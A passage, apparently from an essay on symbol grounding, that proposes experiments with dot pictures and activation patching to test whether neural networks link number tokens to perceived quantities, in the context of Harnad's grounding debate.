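| Modular addition with letters | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these networks both receives quantities and adds two numbers. The closest is AlquBoj and colleagues' perceptron, which received plain numbers and learned modular addition but not multiplication. Access to a number's size can therefore help with one operation and hinder another.

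A fairer test would train the same network on modular addition using pictures of dots, where three dots stand for 3. One control would use pictures of letters, to measure the effect of images alone. Another would use the same pictures of dots with the numbers assigned at random, so that three dots might stand for 5. If the network needed fewer examples only when the number of dots matched the number they stood for, the advantage would come from quantity and not just from richer inputs.

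Experiments can't settle whether grounding is necessary for meaning, but they can establish whether a network has the connection between symbols and perception that Harnad's side requires. Suppose a network learns to add with tokens and also to name the number of dots in a picture. Researchers could take its activity for three dots and insert it in place of its activity for the token "3" in 2 + 3. If the network still answered 5, it would be using the same representation for the symbol and the quantity. Harnad's side could accept this as at least a first step towards grounding. A structuralist could accept the result too, but they would still disagree about a network that had learned only from tokens.
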